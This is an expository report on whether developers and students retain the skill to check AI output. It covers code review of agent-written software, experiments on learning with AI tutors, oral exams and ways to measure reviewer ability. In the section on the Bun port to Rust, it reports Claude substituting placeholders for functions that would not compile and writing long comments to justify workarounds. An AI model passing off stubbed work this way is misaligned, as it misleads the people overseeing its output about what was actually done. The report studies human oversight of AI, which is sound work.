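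| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The developer doesn't know what correct code looks like there |

Experienced developers can be beginners when they review code in an unfamiliar language. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". They had never learned to judge Go code, so no skill had decayed. Agents make such cases more common by letting people work outside their field. In the staff study, an engineer who normally worked on server code used Claude to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built themselves.

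Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. They did not measure how many errors each one lets through. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight could make later models worse if companies train them on these approvals.

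### More code than anyone can read

Even a developer who has kept every skill can read only a limited amount of code. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Over the third quarter, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to read one engineer's daily output in 2024, reading it would now take seven and a half hours.

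These figures don't measure how much code people have to review. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or make clear how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic had also given a much lower figure for the second quarter, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output may have grown quickly over the summer, but the two figures may also measure different things, since a few people running many agents could raise the average far above the typical engineer's output.

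Even an eightfold increase would turn ten minutes of reading into 80. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer would be a useful addition to human review, but it would have missed the other two-thirds of those bugs.

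### How one engineer checked a million lines

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At an assumed careful reading pace of 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, to read that many lines once.

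The new code was even longer. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,520 hours, or 315 eight-hour days, to read them all. In 11 such days, they would read about 35,000 lines, or 3.5%. At its fastest, Claude produced 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take more than three hours to read.

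Sumner therefore relied heavily on tests. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained about 60,600 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after all the tests had passed on all six platforms, and he made sure the tests were really running.

At least two instances of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

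Sumner spent about three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude and tried the method on three files before starting the rest. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the work and looked for recurring problems. When Claude started substituting placeholders for functions that would not compile and writing long comments to justify its workarounds, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Sumner also checked whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" next to the original.

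The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that had worked before), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the release version never added the file. The debugging version worked, and a person comparing the two programs line by line could easily have missed the problem. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

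Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has an interest in presenting the port as a success. The port does show that one person can supervise far more code than they can read, but under unusually good conditions. Unlike a team building a new product, Sumner had an old program that defined what the new one should do and a huge existing test suite.

Like the automated plants in Bainbridge's paper, the port depended on skills that its supervisor had gained by doing the work himself. Sumner had written the first version of Bun in a year without AI, starting by porting a program from Go to Zig. That experience led him to translate everything at once this time, instead of bit by bit.

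### Faults that look like sound code

Experience with human mistakes may not prepare reviewers for an AI's mistakes. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an AI model that changed "break" to "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. As a result, the program started the next round of a loop when it should have left the loop, so it ran endlessly and crashed the system.

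A commenter on the post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review for this change. People usually move code by cutting and pasting it, so a reviewer has little reason to compare the two copies word by word. Someone who had reviewed human work for years might be especially likely to skip that comparison. An automated comparison of the two blocks would have found the difference immediately.

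In another case, AI-generated code relied on a wrong assumption about the rest of the system. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code-review tools, told Fortune (2026) that the code looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the company's database. A reviewer has to know the database as well as the programming language to spot such a fault. CodeRabbit benefits when people worry about these faults, and neither anecdote shows how common they are.

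*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared how these projects changed after adoption with how 1,380 similar projects changed over the same period.

The projects that adopted Cursor added about 29% more lines of code on average, but most of the gain came in the first two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The extra warnings came largely from having more code. Compared with other projects that were growing in the same way, those with Cursor did not have significantly more warnings, but their code was about 9% more complex. Reviewers therefore had more code to read, and some of it was probably harder to follow.

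He and colleagues conclude that projects need to expand quality checks as they produce code faster. Their results don't show that anyone became worse at reviewing, because a skilled reviewer with too little time would let the same problems through. Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, and many may have had little formal review even before. Agents have also improved a lot since early 2025, so the estimated size of these effects may be out of date.

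### Have developers' skills declined?

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen were worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the codebase.

Losing track of a codebase is different from losing the ability to review code. A developer can be good at finding faults and still not know how a particular program works, because an agent wrote most of it last month. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That person has lost track of the code, and a few days with it may be enough to catch up.

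Developers' own reports can also understate or overstate how much skill they have lost. The Finnish accountants discovered how much they had forgotten only after their software was gone. Most developers still have their agents, so they may not have noticed what they have forgotten. Others may notice that they have forgotten a language's syntax and conclude that they are getting worse at programming in general, even if they can still spot a serious fault.

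A limited search found no study that tested how well the same developers reviewed code unaided before and after months of using agents, and no experiment in which experienced developers looked for planted faults in AI-written code.

If skills are declining, debugging is probably among the first to suffer. Developers who review an agent's work still get some practice reading code, but 55% of the staff in Anthropic's survey used Claude for debugging every day, more than for any other task. A developer might sense that a change is wrong but be unable to find the cause without asking the agent that wrote it, like the airline pilots who noticed instrument faults but could not diagnose them.

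### Design judgement and line-by-line reading

Reviewers may no longer need all their old skills. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the developer's core skill is shifting from mastery of syntax to designing, critiquing and reviewing software. On this view, a good reviewer asks whether a new component is necessary, whether it fits the rest of the system and what will happen when the number of users doubles. Tests and other tools can check for misplaced instructions.

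The way people already work gives this view some support. Anthropic's staff consistently kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste" for themselves. Sumner's most important decisions were about how to organise and check the port, and fixing the process saved him from correcting the same mistake many times.

But developers may not keep doing the design themselves. Anthropic reports that the share of its internal Claude Code use that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 9.9% in the six months to August 2025. If developers delegate more design work, they will get less practice at that too.

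Developers also can't ignore details altogether. A single changed word caused the crash that Schneier described, and the program's design played no part in it. A test could have caught the mistake, but thinking of the right test requires knowing how code tends to fail. Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves say that developers still need technical intuition for the final check.

Reviewers may therefore be able to forget much of a language's syntax, but they still need to be able to trace what suspicious code does. It is less clear how future reviewers will acquire design judgement. The experience of today's senior developers can't show whether people can learn it without writing much code, because nearly all of them learned it by writing code.

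## What do students still know when the AI is taken away?

Senior developers learned to judge code by writing it, and students should be getting that kind of practice in every subject. Students who leave their homework to an AI may fail to develop a skill, rather than lose one they already had. To measure this, researchers let people practise with an AI, then compare how they do without it against people who practised without one. The results range from large losses to moderate gains.

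These tests measure how well students work without AI, which is only part of what they need to supervise it. A student who can't solve an equation alone has little to check an AI's solution against, but even one who can may overlook a faulty line.

### Doing well in practice and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what people can still do later without support. Trattner summarises research showing that easy practice can raise scores at the time without making the knowledge last, and that harder practice, such as recalling an answer instead of looking it up, often leads to better results later.

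Homework is mostly hard practice, because students have to remember a formula, choose a method and sometimes discover that it was the wrong one. Research cited in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found that students tend to take this effort as a sign that they are learning badly. A tool that removes the effort can therefore feel like a better way to learn.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and influential test of this question, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. One group practised maths with textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to give hints without giving away the answer. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions,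 according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower on a test taken without it. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and avoided most of that loss, but they scored only about as well on the test as they would have after practicing with a textbook. Students who used AI did not think they had learned less.

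Students took the test in the same session as the practice, so it could not show whether the gap would last. Strömberg and colleagues also point out that the program already contained the practice questions, which made the answers unusually easy to get. Later researchers have studied other tasks, longer periods and the AI tools that students choose for themselves.

### Removing the assistant without warning

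People who lose their AI assistant may do worse because they know less or because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, they recruited 354 American adults online and gave them 15 fraction problems, some as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Just over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". For the last three problems, the assistant was removed without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as giving up.

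The people who had used AI did much worse on the last three problems, but the comparison was unfair. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Along with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the people left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions to begin with.

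A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that the screen changed for both groups. A third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
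|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, fairer version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fairer comparison, the loss in fractions was six percentage points rather than 17, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, which was much smaller.

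A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, but the comparison group had just worked through about a dozen problems unaided, practice that many of the AI users had missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that work feels slower and harder to people who have got used to answers in seconds. However, participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a student in an exam.

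In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But as in the Trio programming trial, people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The few who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, even though both groups had worked unaided. The groups scored similarly on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of ability.

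### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Strömberg and colleagues followed students for much longer. They obtained 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, including homework scores, the time each assignment took and monthly closed-book exam results. Hardly any students used generative AI in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. The students chose their own tools, most often Doubao and DeepSeek.

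The researchers compared the change in each student's results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. After six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% of the pre-AI average, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%.

Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell more slowly, because these exams cover several years of material. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower in the college entrance exam.

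Most of the harm seems to be among students who had the AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI, and with high marks. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students scored about as well in exams. The losses also grew with use, from 5% among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

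These estimates assume that without AI, the users' scores would have changed in the same way as the non-users' scores (parallel trends). This is plausible because the two groups had nearly identical scores and trends beforehand. The assumption could still fail if students turned to AI just as they lost interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such a large fall within six months was extremely rare among students who weren't using AI, with only five cases. Differences in test difficulty between schools don't explain the result either, since scores also fell by about 23% on exams that were the same across the county.

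It is less certain when each student started using AI. Students reported the date from memory in June 2025, and although their teachers had told them to look up their registration date for each tool, nobody verified the answers. The evidence from entrance exams is also weaker than the evidence from monthly exams, because each student sat the entrance exams only once or twice and the researchers could not compare earlier trends.

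I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The fall in maths was 0.84 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 20th percentile. Few things in education have effects that large, yet the students saved only 5 to 6% of their total study time on homework. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. The harm may be shrinking. Five months after students started using AI, the loss was about 25% in early 2023 but 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted.

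Teachers could easily miss this, because each usually sees a student's results in only one subject, where a fall of this size is not unusual. The student's homework also looks better than before. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to score lower on the exam.

### Experiments that found no harm

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI, and students in those sessions scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards.

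Part of that gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15. But in a second test a week later, nobody was seen breaking the rules or admitted to it, and the AI group was still 0.21 ahead. That lead could be due to chance (p = 0.068), though the group's unaided essays were also somewhat better.

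Unlike the Chinese students, who used AI to finish early, the students with AI in this study spent about as long on the task as those without it. They spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most used the AI to explain things. The few who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage a week later. They made up only 9% of AI users, probably about half a dozen people, so this is very weak evidence.

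An experiment with adults in Argentina also found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. Immediately afterwards, and without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case. Among less-educated participants, those who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not. Among more-educated participants, those who had used AI did no worse.

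These people had therefore understood at least some of what the AI helped them write. But the follow-up was about the same case, so it doesn't show that they could solve a new one. Heavy AI users did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

In a decision-making experiment, Karny and colleagues (2024) detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after AI help. Trattner warns against treating such a result as proof that AI has no effect, because an experiment can miss a real difference.

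### AI tutors in schools and universities

Several trials have tested AI as part of ordinary teaching. In such trials, researchers usually give every class the same tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports that students did worse with AI in one randomised university trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026).

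Li and colleagues' own trial had a better outcome. They invited instructors to design AI tools for their courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The tools included practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that asked questions. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

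Li and colleagues attribute the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, but no class in the trial received a standard tool for comparison, and an instructor who has spent months building a tool may also teach with more enthusiasm. The researchers decided only after the trial began to exclude classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use. This was sensible, since such exams can't measure what students know unaided.

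Other trials found little effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy, in a two-year school experiment. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as they did with Khan Academy practice without AI. Students messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied a university course on mathematical proofs. Students with early access to AI help scored higher than other students on homework and slightly lower on a midterm exam without AI, though the midterm difference could be due to chance.

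### Why the results differ

The most useful evidence on answers and hints comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, including the Turkish trial, encouraging people to work with the AI instead of letting it do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a hint-giving tutor than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not improve their exam scores.

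Making students work alone first does not always help, though. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, while others had to read the textbook alone first. Students with continuous access did better by 0.21 standard deviations, according to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. A student who is stuck may gain more from an explanation than from struggling alone for longer.

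The results also depend on what the comparison group does. In the fraction experiments, that group spent the time practising the tested skill. If it had watched a film instead, the AI users might have done as well or better. Some trials use a more demanding comparison by testing AI against human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, tutors checked every message from Google's AI and could rewrite it. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admission test. Both results are consistent with the Turkish trial, because patient tutoring is a very different kind of help from supplying ready answers.

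An immediate test may pick up a benefit that soon fades, as seems to have happened with the Middlebury students who had AI write their essays. It can also miss harm that builds up slowly. The Chinese students' monthly exam scores took about six months to reach their lowest level, probably in part because students needed time to learn to outsource their homework efficiently. Still, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies, or between types of test, so the timing of tests is unlikely to explain everything.

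A teacher can make sure that students use the tool and use it for the right purpose. This could matter for a tool like Khanmigo, which students seldom turned to when they made mistakes. But merely keeping children using the tool is probably not enough. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of a reading tutor in which nearly half the children left to use it independently never did, and in-person helpers added only one to four minutes of use a week. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. A teacher who builds a lesson around the AI does more than supervise, but to test whether this makes the difference, researchers would need to give the same tool to classes with and without such lessons.

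## Can students explain the reports they hand in?

Most experiments that take AI away from students give them new problems to solve. A teacher can also question students about work they have already submitted, which comes closer to testing whether they can supervise AI. Students who submit a report as their own are responsible for its claims, whoever drafted them, so they must be able to judge and defend those claims.

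Some students already see themselves as supervisors. Dickinson and Marshall studied how UK students learn with AI, and one postgraduate with an average of 80% told them that AI did as much of the work as possible in subjects the student disliked. The student's "human contribution" was to check for hallucinations (facts the AI had made up), bias and anything else that might lower the grade.

The comparison with drivers and developers is weak in one important way, because a school sets a report mainly so that the student will learn from writing it. A student who corrects every error in an AI's draft will hand in a sound report, but may have missed the reading and reasoning the teacher wanted them to practise. Students are also still learning the subject, so many lack the knowledge an experienced developer brings to a review.

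### Good reports and weaker explanations

*AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence* (Tran, 2026) compared the coursework of 1,498 undergraduates with what they could explain without a phone or computer. They came from 38 classes, mainly in the social sciences, humanities and communication, at a Vietnamese public university. They prepared reports and slides outside class, and nearly all used AI. In class, they answered questions such as why they had ordered the argument as they did. They also had about ten minutes to summarise each section in writing from memory and explain how the sections fitted together.

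On a ten-point scale, the assignments averaged 7.62, the oral answers 5.88 and the written recall 5.21. The two checks together averaged 5.55, 2.07 points below the assignments. In Tran's marking scheme, a score of 5 or 6 means basic, partial understanding.

AI can't account for the whole gap, because the checks were a different and probably harder task than writing the report. Students could consult their sources while writing, but had to rely on memory in class. Scores on the two checks also differed by 0.67 points, even though both covered the same work. Many assignments were group projects, and a student who wrote one section may know little about the rest.

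Tran could not isolate the effect of AI because too few students had written similar reports without it to form a comparison group. The closest available comparison is between students with different access to AI.

| Reported AI access | Students | Assignment | Knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | 689 | 7.82 | 5.62 | 2.20 |
| Free tools | 554 | 7.49 | 5.71 | 1.78 |
| Occasional use | 255 | 7.31 | 5.61 | 1.70 |

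Students with paid subscriptions had the largest gap, almost entirely because they handed in better assignments. They knew about as much as everyone else. AI may therefore have improved the reports without improving what students knew, but these figures don't show that it reduced their knowledge.

The exact numbers are also doubtful. One instructor taught the classes and marked everything. Tran describes questioning about ten students in a typical class, or roughly 380 in total, yet gives oral scores for all 1,498. Tran also reports that 28.4% of students had a gap of one point or less and that the 25th percentile was 1.12, but these figures can't both be right.

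Some students had trouble explaining their work even before ChatGPT. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their code.

Dickinson and Marshall also think the problem is older than AI. In their survey of 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions, 38% said they sometimes submit work they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. This is less serious than it sounds, because a student who understands an argument may still have to look up where a figure came from. The survey also found that 47% worried their grades didn't fully reflect what they knew, though some of them may have thought they deserved a higher grade. Only 14% said they would feel anxious or worse if a tutor asked them to explain the reasoning in their latest assignment without notes.

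### Design students who could not define their own terms

In *When Students Can Generate but Cannot Explain*, Bawa and Mpako studied 38 third-year graphic design students at a technical university in Ghana. The students presented a research poster and a brand identity and answered questions about each. They could use AI for research and ideas, but the lecturer had warned them that they would have to defend every element.

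Thirty-four of the 38 could not define at least three terms from their own work, and 27 gave an explanation that didn't match what they had submitted. One student's slide included a sentence in praise of complementary colour schemes. Asked for an example, the student suggested blue and green, which are neighbours on the colour wheel, and then said the AI had written the sentence.

The marking was strict, however. "Study of signs" is a reasonable short definition of semiotics, and "many meanings" is a reasonable one of polysemy, but Bawa and Mpako counted both as failures because students could not distinguish between types of sign or apply polysemy to an image. Earlier courses had not required students to explain their work, and nerves or difficulty with English may have made some answers worse.

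The researchers concluded from signs such as stock phrases and image style that 31 students had used AI extensively, but only eight students acknowledged using it during their presentations. The lecturer was also the main researcher, and there was no comparison group. The study shows convincingly that some students submitted words they did not understand, but it can't show how much of this was caused by AI.

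### How an oral defence works

In an oral defence, an examiner questions a student about work they have already submitted. Brown and Jayakumar (2026), in *Use of Oral Exams*, describe the procedure they introduced at Ohio State University for 53 students learning to program for materials engineering:

1. Two weeks before the first exam, students learn what kinds of questions to expect.
2. They have a week to solve three problems at home and may use AI.
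3. In class, the examiner picks one of the three problems at random and questions the student about it for around eight minutes. The student can look at their code.
4. The student explains the problem and their solution in simple terms, says how they know the answer is reasonable (or why they think it is wrong), and changes the code to do something slightly different.
5. The examiner asks follow-up questions, gives a hint if the student is stuck, and moves on once they have heard enough to give a mark.

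Because the problem is chosen at random, students have to understand all three, although the examiner has time for only one. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a physics version in which students get ten minutes to reread their solution before presenting it. The assistant tells them at once whether they have passed, and they can appeal by repeating the defence with the instructor.

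Teachers at several US colleges have reported good experiences with oral exams. In *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’*, Gecker (2026) describes a biomedical engineering class of 70 at Cornell in which each student defends their written problem sets in 20-minute sessions. Only the defence counts towards the grade. Several students were nervous at first but came to prefer it, and one said that having to admit ignorance to someone's face made her realise she should study. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) report that they introduced an oral exam at New York University (NYU) after finding that many students who had submitted thoughtful project analyses could not explain a single decision in them.

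These accounts come from teachers who chose the format and from students willing to talk about it. None includes a comparison with what similar classes learned without a defence. But expecting questions may change how students use AI. One biomedical science student who spoke to Dickinson and Marshall said they have the AI explain the material before an exam and quiz them until they can do it alone, but for coursework they just want help getting it finished.

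An oral defence also lets teachers keep setting coursework. In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, called for stronger safeguards against AI in assessment. Rust (2026) argued in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities could do this without scrapping coursework and going back to traditional exams.

### What it costs

Questioning all 70 Cornell students for 20 minutes each takes more than 23 hours, and the class does this several times a semester. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. The exams took about 180 staff hours. Questioning accounts for only about 105 of those hours, so organising the exams must have taken much of the rest.

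Oral assessments add less marking time if they replace other marking. In the University of Sydney's *'Tell me what you learned'*, teachers at its business school found that oral sessions of 10 to 15 minutes took about as long as marking written assignments had. Students also appealed against their marks less often.

AI can now do the questioning too. At NYU, a voice system examined 36 students in one term and 37 in the next. Marking the first group cost about $10, on top of a $99 monthly voice subscription. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human examiners would have cost about $750.

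Sarne and colleagues had an AI examiner ask 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel three questions about specific lines of their own code, which the students answered by typing. On the last exercise, students' marks for explaining their code had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), but rose with their average degree grade (a correlation of 0.42). This suggests that the questioning revealed differences in understanding that the submitted code did not. However, degree grades are only a rough check on the AI's marks, and the researchers did not compare those marks with human examiners' marks.

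### Nerves, language and consistency

At NYU, 83% of the students surveyed in the first group found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. The share fell to 63% in the second group, after the researchers replaced a voice students found aggressive and reduced how often the AI asked several questions at once. About two-thirds of students in both groups thought the exam tested their real understanding. Practice may also reduce stress, since *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research in which stress fell after students' first oral exam.

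Nerves also make a poor answer harder to interpret. Brownlie (2026) points out in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* that a student who wrote every word may freeze, while another may have rehearsed convincing answers with an AI.

Students who speak slowly or in a second language may know more than they can say in the time allowed. An international student at NYU said the hard part was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) warns that marking fluency penalises students who stammer. The Sydney teachers see some advantages for second-language speakers, who don't need perfect grammar and can clarify a point when the examiner misunderstands. The Bar-Ilan exam avoided some of these problems by letting students type in either Hebrew or English.

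Examiners can also treat students very differently. Brownlie cites a study of Norwegian secondary schools in which the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Brown and Jayakumar randomly divided their students between the instructor and two teaching assistants, and the instructor gave significantly lower marks. They raised the instructor's marks until the averages matched, which removed the overall difference but could not correct disagreements about individual students. They also wrote a more detailed marking guide for the next exam.

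AI examiners have similar problems. The three AI models that marked the first NYU exams agreed on only 29% of the scores at first, and on 74% after reading one another's reasons. Even full agreement would not show that the marks were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the first group's exams. The instructor was more lenient than the stricter models, but accepted most of their lower marks after seeing the evidence for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe this comparison as informal, and have not yet run a controlled one in which experts mark without seeing the AI's scores.

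### Could a student who explains a report have found its errors?

To explain a report, a student needs to know what it claims and why, but finding its errors also requires doubting it and checking it against something else, such as the original source or a rough calculation. A student who shares the AI's misunderstanding can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Another may explain a statistical method perfectly without having checked that the AI copied the data correctly.

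Failing to explain a report is therefore more informative than succeeding. A student who doesn't know what complementary colours are is unlikely to notice when a report gets them wrong. They might still catch an invented reference, because anyone can look it up. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of students' accounts, concludes that students catch easily checked errors such as these but miss flawed reasoning, which they need subject knowledge to spot. These accounts can't show how much students miss, because students can't report errors they didn't notice.

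*VArsity* (2025) tested this more directly. Thirty power engineering students had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an AI model. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they caught 50 of 90 errors, or 56%. They were looking for mistakes, so they would probably have caught fewer in a draft they had no reason to doubt.

One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then did not know how to proceed. This student could probably have explained the whole calculation. People who do the work themselves can check an AI well only if they don't make the same mistakes.

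The exercise covered a single problem in one class, and the AI's output was an engineering solution, not a written report. The study also didn't report how well the same students could explain a solution, so the results can't show how closely the two abilities are related.

Examiners can ask students directly about checking. Brown and Jayakumar, for example, ask them how they know an answer is reasonable. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a stricter defence of students' code, in which the teacher first removes all the comments so that students can't read out the AI's explanations. Students get separate marks for understanding the code and for verifying the results, and anyone whose verification mark is too low fails, whatever their total. But students can learn which checks to describe, so a convincing answer doesn't prove that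 they would find a fault in unfamiliar work.

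## How can one tell whether the capacity is still there?

The most direct way to find out whether someone can still catch an automated system's errors is to give them work containing known errors and see which they find. Organisations often rely on evidence that is easier to collect, such as a reviewer's job title, training record or approvals, but none of it measures this ability.

### Titles, training, approvals and assisted results

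Expert status is a poor guide to how many errors someone will find. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. More than 400 reviewers read each paper and found, on average, only about three of the nine errors. Some may have stopped once they had seen enough to reject the paper, so they could probably have found more.

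Hours of training don't prove that someone has the skill either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials' results varied and the pooled estimate was imprecise, so some kinds of training may work.

An approval shows only that someone clicked a button. If an agent's code is sound 95% of the time, a developer who approves all of it without reading it will be right 95% of the time.

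Good results with a tool may come mostly from the tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who used the AI gave 0.22 more correct answers a minute with help than they did alone afterwards. In the last stage they averaged 3.42 a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked for help, but people who were slower to begin with may have been more likely to ask.

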